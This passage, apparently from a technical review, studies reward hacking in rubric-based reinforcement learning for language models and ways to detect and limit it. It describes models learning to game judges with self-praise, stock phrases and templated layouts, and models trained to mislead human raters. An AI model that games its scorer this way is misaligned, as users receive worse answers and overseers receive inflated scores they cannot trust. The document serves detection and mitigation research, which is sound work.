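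$$\Delta = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[\ell(y_{ij}\mid x_i) - \ell(y_{ij}\mid x_i, C_i)\big]$$

Here *M* is the number of prompts (300) and *K* the number of answers to each (10). *y*<sub>ij</sub> is answer *j* to prompt *x*<sub>i</sub>, *C*<sub>i</sub> is that prompt's rubric, and ℓ is the answer's log-probability divided by its number of tokens.

The gap is normally negative, because an answer written with the rubric is more probable when the rubric is present. Suppose the answers average −0.60 per token with the rubric and −0.95 without it. The gap is −0.35, so the rubric makes a typical token about 1.4 times as probable. If the averages later in training are −0.60 and −0.75, the gap has narrowed to −0.15, and the way the producer writes without the rubric is now much closer to the way it writes with it.

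The gap is informative only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel of three stronger models scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the criteria in its instructions, higher than the model scored without them at any point in training. A change in the gap therefore mostly reflects the ordinary answers becoming more or less like those written with the rubric.

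The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 across the four main runs. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in mid-run and then stalled or widened. With the strong judge, it kept narrowing to the end. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the last step, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop the runs with the weak judge.

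The medical run with the weak judge gave similar results for larger producers:

| Producer | Step where the panel's score is highest | Step where the gap is closest to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion parameters | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion parameters | 400 | 325 |

Choosing the step with the best gap lost at most 0.13 per cent of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent for the step with the highest training score. Both losses are small, so in these runs choosing by the gap would have saved a lot of computing but improved quality only slightly. Longer answers don't explain the result. In medicine, answers grew more with the weak judge (4.1-fold) than with the strong one (2.8-fold), yet the gap stalled with the weak judge.

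The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because the rubric defines the target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on most prompts. Another limitation is that a developer can recognise the gap's best value only after the run has passed it.

### Reading the training logs

Researchers can log the prompts, answers and scores from every training run, and a trick that the producer has begun to overuse should be visible in the log. But to test whether anyone can tell from a log when gaming began, they need runs where they already know when it began.

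*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) creates such runs with CHERRL, a set-up that gives the scorer a known bias. One judge marks each answer against the rubric, which produces a clean score. A second judge checks for one irrelevant feature, which earns the answer a bonus of 0.5. The producer trains on the total, and the researchers record the two parts separately.

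They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with checkable requirements. The rewarded features were particular words or phrases (such as "feel free"), a warm closing, self-praise and a fixed layout. They defined the onset of gaming as the first step where the total score exceeded the clean score by a set margin on average and the feature appeared in a set share of top-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of margin and share and used the most common result.

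| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range over the twelve combinations | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

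The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) and poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any gaming. If 10 per cent of good answers and 17 per cent of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 10 to 90 and 17 to 83, and the ratio is 0.54. Within each dataset, the higher the ratio, the earlier gaming began. A likely reason is that training reinforces whatever good answers contain, so a feature often found in them becomes common even without the bonus. Self-praise was more typical of poor answers, so this effect would not have made it more common.

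There were only six runs, and the pattern doesn't hold between datasets. When the researchers doubled the bonus, the layout on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than the particular words on HealthBench (0.95 against 0.87), yet gaming started at step 262 with the layout and at step 70 with the words. The ratio also gives little warning, since the earliest gaming started only eight steps after the 60-step window closed. It is still worth calculating for features that a developer suspects, such as headings or assurances of accuracy. A low ratio suggests that gaming will start later, but it may still happen.

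Once gaming started, it usually spread fast. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the share of top-scoring answers containing them rose from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 steps, so a check every 50 steps could have missed the whole rise. The fixed layout spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent. When asked directly for that layout, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

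No gaming appeared in two other settings, a warm closing on VerInstruct and a fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the producer hardly ever tried these features because they are so rare in those tasks, and that it might have found them in a longer run.

A general benchmark can also fail to show the damage. After training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus, the producer scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training on the clean score alone. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, training with the bonus led to the higher score, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judging model shares some of the preferences the producer had learned to satisfy.

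They then built an agent to read the logs. It is a language model with tools for sampling answers and running calculations, and it receives the steps, prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores. The agent compares early answers with late ones and forms a hypothesis about what changed. It then counts how often that change appears in answers from the steps in between, and narrows the search to the point where the count starts to rise sharply.

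The best version detected gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the layout run, where gaming developed slowly. Its estimate there was step 383, 82 steps after the reference onset but within the range. Its other five estimates were off by 16 steps or fewer. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected gaming in every run, but its estimates were off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the underlying model. Simpler monitors that examined sampled steps one at a time missed the gaming in three of the six runs, even when given the scores.

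The agent costs only about five US cents per run, but every log in this test contained gaming, so its false alarm rate is unknown. It also sometimes described its findings poorly. For example, it labelled the "feel free" run as growth in length, although its evidence included the phrase itself. Gaming that changes the meaning of answers without repeating a phrase or layout would probably be harder to find.

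People who read logs by hand should sample the middle of the run as well as the ends. In the run where gaming began at step 116, an early version of the agent compared only the first and last steps and put the onset at step 631, the last step it examined.

### A second judge kept out of training

An ordinary run has no clean score, and the closest substitute is a reference judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used one during training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Qwen3-8B also answered prompts from outside the training data, and both GPT-4o-mini and the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked those answers against the same rubrics. The medical test used HealthBench-Hard, the 1,000 most difficult conversations in HealthBench.

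In the medical run without the paper's proposed remedy, the two scores rose together at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The reference judge's score fell more steeply in science.

| Percentages | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Reference judge's highest score | 31.2 | 67.5 |
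| Reference judge's average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Training judge's lead over the reference judge, steps 400–600 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| Score on the training prompts, steps 400–600 | 98.0 | 94.8 |

The last row is what a developer without a second judge would have seen.

The training judge's lead isn't itself evidence of gaming. Write *Q* for the true quality of the answers, *a* for the training judge's bias and *b* for the reference judge's. The two scores and the difference between them are then

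$$T = Q + a, \qquad R = Q + b, \qquad T - R = a - b$$

If the judges' biases are fixed, both scores rise and fall with *Q*, and the difference between them stays constant, even if it is large. A constant difference of 29 points could mean that GPT-4o-mini is a lenient marker. In the medical run, the difference widened from 29 to 44 points, and one score fell while the other rose, so at least one judge's bias must have changed as the producer's answers changed.

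The equations don't show which judge's bias changed. The reference judge's score would also have fallen if that judge had become harsher on a style that training made common. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and looked at the marks and the answers. At step 600, the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected 41.5 per cent of the medical criteria they marked. The reverse happened on only 2.5 per cent.

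On about two criteria in five, the training judge gave credit that the reference judge refused. A lenient judge would produce the same one-sided pattern, so the answers themselves are better evidence than this disagreement. A reader would also notice the faults in the late answers, which consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists and, in science, always ran up to the length limit.

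A second judge can't detect errors it shares with the training judge or faults its rubric doesn't mention. The physicians' rubrics reduce the problem here because the producer never trained on them.

The cost is manageable if the second judge marks only test answers. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 and $15. If marking each answer takes 3,000 tokens of reading and 1,000 of writing, marking 1,000 answers costs about $1 with GPT-4o-mini and $24 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Thirty such checks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $720. Using 300 prompts per check would reduce that to $216 but make each average score less certain. If scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 1.7 points with 300 prompts and 0.9 with 1,000. The whole medical decline was about 3 points, so it could go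 unnoticed for some time with a small test set, although reusing the same prompts helps.

### Checking the judges against people

A reference judge is worth using only if experts would agree with it. Mahmoud and colleagues reject a credit only when all three panel members reject it. This rule matched experts' marks about as well as the individual members did, with a macro-F1 of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. Suppose experts mark 60 criteria met and 40 not met, and the panel agrees on 50 of the passes and 31 of the fails. Macro-F1 is then about 80, and the panel differs from the experts on nearly one mark in five. The panel's agreement with experts is close to the agreement between human markers on similar tests, according to the paper. It is high enough to compare averages over hundreds of prompts, but too low to settle a dispute over a single answer.

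The experts marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by models trained on these rubrics. The panel might agree less with experts on answers from a model trained to satisfy a judge. A developer should therefore have experts mark some answers from late in training, when such disagreement is most likely.

People can also be wrong, especially in a hurry. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared human approval with correctness before and after training language models on rewards meant to reflect human judgement. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly. The researchers had the right answers and a full set of program tests, so they could check whether the work people approved was correct.

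Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three experiments but hardly changed correctness. People also accepted more wrong answers. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests people wrote for them.

These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They corrected and reran only one of the experiments, and found no evidence for the original claims. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people.

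A developer can still use the method by mixing questions with known answers into any human evaluation and tracking both how often people approve an answer and how often the approved answers are right. If only the approval rate rises, the producer may have become more convincing without becoming more useful.

For many questions, the right answer becomes known only after people have rated the reply. *RLHS* (2025), a study of simulated hindsight, tested chatbots with people in a marketplace task. Users' satisfaction with a model trained on immediate feedback fell sharply once they learned how their choices had turned out. That model had scored slightly higher on immediate satisfaction than one trained on simulated outcomes, but it left users worse off. A simple addition to a satisfaction survey is to ask the same people again once the result is known.

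### What users achieve

An accurate answer helps only if the person who asked can obtain it, understand it and act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. For each scenario, they had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

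The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Participants in the control group could use any source, and usually chose a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
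| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

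The models lost accuracy in conversation partly because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers examined, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

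Participants also dropped some of the models' correct suggestions when making their decisions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. A rubric that gives credit for each relevant condition would have rewarded these conversations, even though most participants listed no correct condition.

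Tests without human participants didn't predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions for a scenario, while participants using it scored below 20 per cent on the scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results for each scenario had no relationship to the participants' results. They also varied much too little, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario.

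The trial shows that the accuracy of a model's answers can be a very poor estimate of what people achieve with its help, in a field where developers often use rubric scores. It isn't evidence of gaming, because it didn't compare a model before and after training on a score. The participants weren't actually ill, and the trial dates from autumn 2024, so newer models might do better.

Such a trial can cost less than a developer might expect. Payments to the 1,298 participants came to about £2,900, at £2.25 each, although the doctors' time and the preparation cost more. The size needed depends on the improvement a developer hopes to detect. Each group needs about 370 independent responses for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 35 to 45 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a rise from 35 to 40 per cent, each group needs about 1,470.

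### A schedule for one training run

The schedule below is for a run of about 600 steps. The automatic measures run throughout, and their warnings determine when people should look at the answers.

| When | What to do | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Set aside 1,000 test prompts. Have both judges mark the original model's answers, and have experts mark 100 of them. | A judge disagrees with the experts mainly on one type of question or criterion |
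| Steps 1–60 | Calculate odds ratios for suspected features, such as self-praise, headings and stock warnings. | A ratio near or above 1 for a feature that doesn't help the reader |
| Every step | Save the answers and scores, and count the suspected features in top-scoring answers. | A feature spreads quickly |
| Every 20 steps | Measure the self-internalization gap on 300 prompts, and have both judges mark the test answers. | The gap stops narrowing, or the reference score falls over several checks while the training score rises |
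| Every 100 steps, and after any warning | Run a log-reading agent, and have a person read top-scoring answers from across the run. | The answers share a new habit that doesn't serve the question |
| When choosing a version to keep | Have experts compare its answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric or knowing which is which. Include questions with known answers. | Experts prefer the original, or approval rises without correctness |
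| Before release | Randomly assign users to the new model, the original model or their usual sources, and measure what they decide or do. | Users of the new model do no better than the others |

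## How far to train before the score misleads

The schedule above depends on noticing when answers stop improving while the score keeps rising. Such a turning point can occur even if the scorer agrees well with true quality at the start. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a producer gives one of three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Score |
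|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

C scores highest because 40 per cent of the score comes from an irrelevant feature, which C has in full. But C is so rare at the start that score and quality have a correlation of 0.88, and a developer who checked the scorer on a sample of these answers would probably approve it. Best-of-*n* selection then gives these averages:

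| *n* | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.640 | 0.41 |

Quality rises at first because selection replaces B with A. At *n* = 4, B survives only about 6 per cent of the time, so further gains in score come almost entirely from replacing A with C. By *n* = 20, quality is below its starting level.

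### The curves measured in 2022

Measuring this effect on a real language model would take many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They defined true quality as this "gold" model's score. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a producer against each smaller model and recorded the gold score throughout.

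Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised producer and the starting one. The gain in gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; R = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; R = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

A larger *a* means faster improvement at first, and a larger *b* means an earlier decline. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so each *d* corresponds to a number of answers. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the curve gives:

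| *d* | Answers to choose from | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The peak is at *a*/2*b*. Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, although the winning answers have much higher scores.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, instead of twice. This curve is infinitely steep at *d* = 0, so it probably doesn't describe the very beginning of training. The best-of-*n* curve has stronger support, because Gao and colleagues chose it using results up to *n* = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to 60,000.

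Random error makes gains look larger than they are, but it wouldn't by itself make quality fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average then has an expected quality one point above average, and one that scores ten points above has an expected quality five points above. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but further selection still helps. For quality to fall, the scorer's errors must change as training moves the answers away from those the scorer learned from. Gao and colleagues suggest length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the scorer's training data, the scorer may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

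Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so the gold score rose higher before it fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped all of them. Training on four times as many new comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A larger producer started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same *d*.

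The KL penalty was less useful than its popularity suggests. Changing its strength did not change the gold score at a given distance from the producer's starting point. A stronger penalty made the producer settle closer to that point, much as stopping early would. It also allowed a higher training score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the training and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

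Reinforcement learning moved the producer much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* did for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may be badly wrong for the other.

These experiments used models that are now old, and a gold model is not a person, but the general pattern has held up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a producer directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The win rate again rose and then fell as the producer moved further from its starting point. With loose KL limits, it peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*, so the rise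 and fall is better established than either formula.

### How more comparisons move the limit

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, they prove that

$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

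where σ is the standard deviation of true quality across answers, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that would be relevant to a given prompt.

The logarithm arises because the best of *N* independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, roughly σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. However hard a producer optimises, it can't reliably do better than the best answer it has information about.

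Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that *K* grow in line with log(*pM*). With *p* = 0.01, log(*pM*) is 6.9 for 100,000 comparisons and 9.2 for a million. If *K* rises to match, ten times as much labelling increases the achievable gain by only about 15 per cent.

The proof assumes that the true qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed. It also assumes that whoever picks the pairs to compare has no information about the answers' quality, which excludes the common practice of collecting new comparisons on the best answers so far. The theorem puts a ceiling on the gain but doesn't predict a fall. With the ideal score used in the proof, the gain levels off without declining, so log(*pM*) marks roughly where there is little left to gain, not necessarily where harm begins. Developers also can't easily measure *p*, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.3 to the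 recommended limit.

The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0 per cent for log *M*, 80.3 for √*M* and 57.1 for a straight line in *M*. When the researchers added noise to the labels, log *M* fitted this model's results slightly better than √(log *M*). This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence that the formula needs the square root.

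Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurred, so they didn't test the recommended limit itself. They also used no human preferences, and they selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a producer.

### Could a better score remove the need to stop?

If a score could never mislead, training on it would need no stopping rule. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a score and a measure of true quality "unhackable" if no change in the producer can raise one while lowering the other. They prove that, if the producer may give any mixture of answers, a pair is unhackable only if one measure is the same for every producer, which makes it useless for training, or both measures rank all producers in the same order.

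Suppose the possible answers to a question are full, partial and empty, and a coarse scorer gives credit only to the full one.

| Producer | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the full answer | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the partial answer | 0.8 | 0 |
| Always gives the empty answer | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the full answer 10% of the time and the empty one 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Among producers that always give the same answer, a higher score never means lower quality. But replacing the producer that always gives the partial answer with the mixed producer raises the score from 0 to 0.1 and lowers quality from 0.8 to 0.1.

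The proof relies on averages being linear. With three answers, every possible producer is a point in a triangle. Producers with equal average quality lie along parallel lines, and so do producers with equal average scores. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, a small step from any point inside the triangle can raise the score and lower quality. The only way to prevent this is for the two sets of lines to coincide and both measures to rise in the same direction. In the example, the partial answer must therefore score exactly 0.8.

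No realistic scorer can meet that standard, but one that comes close may do little harm. If the partial answer scored 0.7, the pair would still be hackable, but no change that raised the score could reduce quality by more than 0.1. With the coarse scorer, the possible loss is nearly 0.8. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring reversals below some tolerance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives such a tolerance for a related problem, where the error is in a model of the environment rather than in the score.

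The theorem also depends on which producers are possible. Considering only producers with nearly the best score doesn't help, because small adjustments in every direction are still possible. But Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite list of producers has an unhackable score that isn't just the true ranking again. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this second theorem for lists of two, where any score that separates the producers either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it. A list of three can have such an unhackable score, as with the three single-answer producers in the table. The finite case doesn't cover training, which adjusts probabilities continuously, but it does cover choosing among 30 saved versions of a producer. For that choice, the reference judge only has to rank those 30 versions correctly.

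A reward is "hackable" if a harmful change exists, even if training never leads to it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on incorrect rewards in small simulated environments such as grids and cliffs. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, although nearly all such pairs of true and incorrect rewards would be hackable in the strict sense. They also derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall in problems of this kind.

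*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to what a developer cares about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, a score that correlates with quality at the start is hackable if the producer that maximises it is worse than the starting producer. By this definition the coarse scorer is not hackable, since the producer that maximises its score always gives the full answer. The scorer with answers A, B and C is hackable, since the producer that maximises its score always gives C, whose quality of 0.4 is well below the starting average of 0.74.

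### When a KL limit gives no protection

Developers who can't observe true quality often limit KL divergence instead. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail completely. They treat the score as true quality plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Some producers can then reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence from the starting producer, while being no more useful. Suppose the chance that an answer is overrated by more than *t* points is 1 in *t*². Answers overrated by more than 1,000 points then start with a probability of one in a million, and they are overrated by 2,000 points on average. Raising their probability to one in a thousand adds about two points to the average score, with a divergence of only 0.006. With answers overrated by more than a million points, the same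 gain requires a divergence of 0.000013.

This can't happen to a rubric score between 0 and 1, because the errors in a bounded score can't be huge. It may also be uncommon in reward models. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two public reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens that one of the models scored too highly. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35.

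Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed a decline in quality. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors and quality not being independent, with the most overrated answers tending to be bad ones, as Answer C is. Bounding the score therefore prevents the catastrophic case, but quality can still rise and then fall.

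*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which optimisation stays useful if true quality has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on large increases in probability. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the factor by which training multiplied each answer's probability, over the trained producer's answers, and then takes the logarithm. In the example above, it is about 0.69 in both cases, while KL divergence shrinks towards zero. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average score finite for a family of heavy tails, though these thin out faster than the tail in the example. In their experiments, higher orders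 of Rényi divergence also kept the training score closer to a gold score than KL did. Such a limit prevents rare, extreme errors from dominating, but a scorer with moderate, consistent biases can still mislead.

### A stopping rule and its weak points

None of these results gives a safe distance that a developer can look up, so the decision has to rest on measurements from the run itself. In the rubric runs described earlier, training past the peak cost anything from under 1 per cent to about a quarter of the best reference score. A workable rule is:

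1. Before training, divide the test prompts into one set for deciding when to stop and another for reporting the result.
2. At each 20-step check in the schedule, save the producer and record its KL divergence and its reference score on the first set.
3. Average each reading with the two before it.
4. Stop when this average has been more than two standard errors below its best value for three checks in a row. Also stop if the divergence reaches a limit based on earlier runs with the same method and scorer.
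5. Keep the earliest version whose average is within one standard error of the best.
6. Report that version's result on the second set of prompts.

Keeping the earliest good version is a precaution. That version has changed less from the starting producer than later ones have, so training has had less opportunity to exploit errors that the two judges share.

The peak is hard to find exactly because the curve is nearly flat around it. In the worked example, the true gain is within 4 per cent of its maximum for any *n* between about 34 and 860, so missing the peak slightly makes little difference. However, noise can make the result look better than it is. If true quality stayed constant and 30 checks had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the highest reading would be about 1.8 points too high on average. The second set of prompts gives an estimate without this bias.

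A mistaken reference judge does more damage. Suppose true gain follows the worked curve, with *b* = 0.25, but the reference judge detects only four-fifths of the decline, so its scores follow the curve with *b* = 0.2. Those scores peak at *d* = 2.5, where the true gain is still 0.94. If the judge detects only half of the decline, its scores peak at *d* = 4, where the true gain is zero, so a developer who followed the rule correctly would keep a producer no better than the original.

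One example from Gao and colleagues' results shows the gold model giving a questionable score. The prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the smaller reward model rated "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. The top-rated answer among 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The top-rated answer among 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though most people would consider the sponge a better answer.

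The gold score for this prompt also fell and rose again, whereas the average followed a smooth curve. Gold scores can peak at different distances for different kinds of prompt, and an average can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose *a* is 1 for every prompt, while *b* is 0.25 for nine prompts in ten and 1 for the rest. Average gain peaks at *d* = 1.54, where the majority have gained 0.95 and the minority have lost 0.83 compared with no optimisation. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyses selection one prompt at a time and finds that the risk depends on how that prompt's scores are distributed near the top.

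With best-of-*n*, a developer can use a smaller *n* for the fragile prompts. Reinforcement learning produces one model for all prompts, so the developer should break down the reference score by kind of prompt before deciding whether to continue. If answers to medication questions fall below their starting quality while all other answers improve, the developer can stop training, or remove those questions from the training set and check that the answers to them recover.

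## Changing the training so that the score is harder to exploit

Stopping a run at its peak limits the damage from a flawed score, but the flaws remain. Researchers have also tried changing the training so that a producer gains less from exploiting them. Most of the evidence comes from small models, often with a single run for each setting.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues removed a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step and scored the answers on the rest. The method is named after dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units in a neural network so that it can't depend on any one of them. A producer that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized" earns those points only on the steps where that criterion counts. At least three criteria are kept at each step, and tests always use the whole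 rubric. Removing criteria requires no extra calls to the training judge, which already marks all of them in one call.

When a training step leaves out some of the scoring criteria, it must leave out the same ones for every answer to a prompt. Otherwise, two identical answers could get different scores because one was scored on criteria they both meet and the other on criteria they both miss. GRPO would then make the first more probable and the second less probable.

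The effect on training can be worked out for the simple case where each criterion has a probability *f* of being dropped. Write *w*<sub>k</sub> for the weight of criterion *k*. Write *d*<sub>k</sub> for the answer's mark on it (1 or 0) minus the group's average mark. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's lead over its group is the sum of *w*<sub>k</sub>*d*<sub>k</sub>. Under dropout, this lead has

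$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k d_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$$

Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points. One gets all 4 from a single criterion, and the other gets 1 from each of four criteria. When *f* is one half, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Training therefore reinforces the first answer less steadily.

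Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as intuition. Noise averages out over many steps, and a template that satisfies many generic criteria at once would get a steadier signal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a more lasting effect. If the answers in a group differ on only one criterion, they get their usual advantages when that criterion is counted and none when it is dropped, so the criterion's average influence falls by half. If one answer is better on many criteria, its advantage stays close to full strength.

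Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. In the medical training data, the rubric for a question about nursemaid's elbow, an injury common in small children, has three criteria that check whether the answer says the injury becomes less common after about age five. If dropout removes each criterion with a probability of one half, it removes all three on only 12.5 per cent of steps. On the other steps, at least one still rewards the statement. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and removes each group as a unit, so it removes all three on 50 per cent of steps.

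### What dropout gains over stopping early

The table gives the reference judge's scores for Qwen3-8B, in per cent. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, highest | Medicine, late | Science, highest | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

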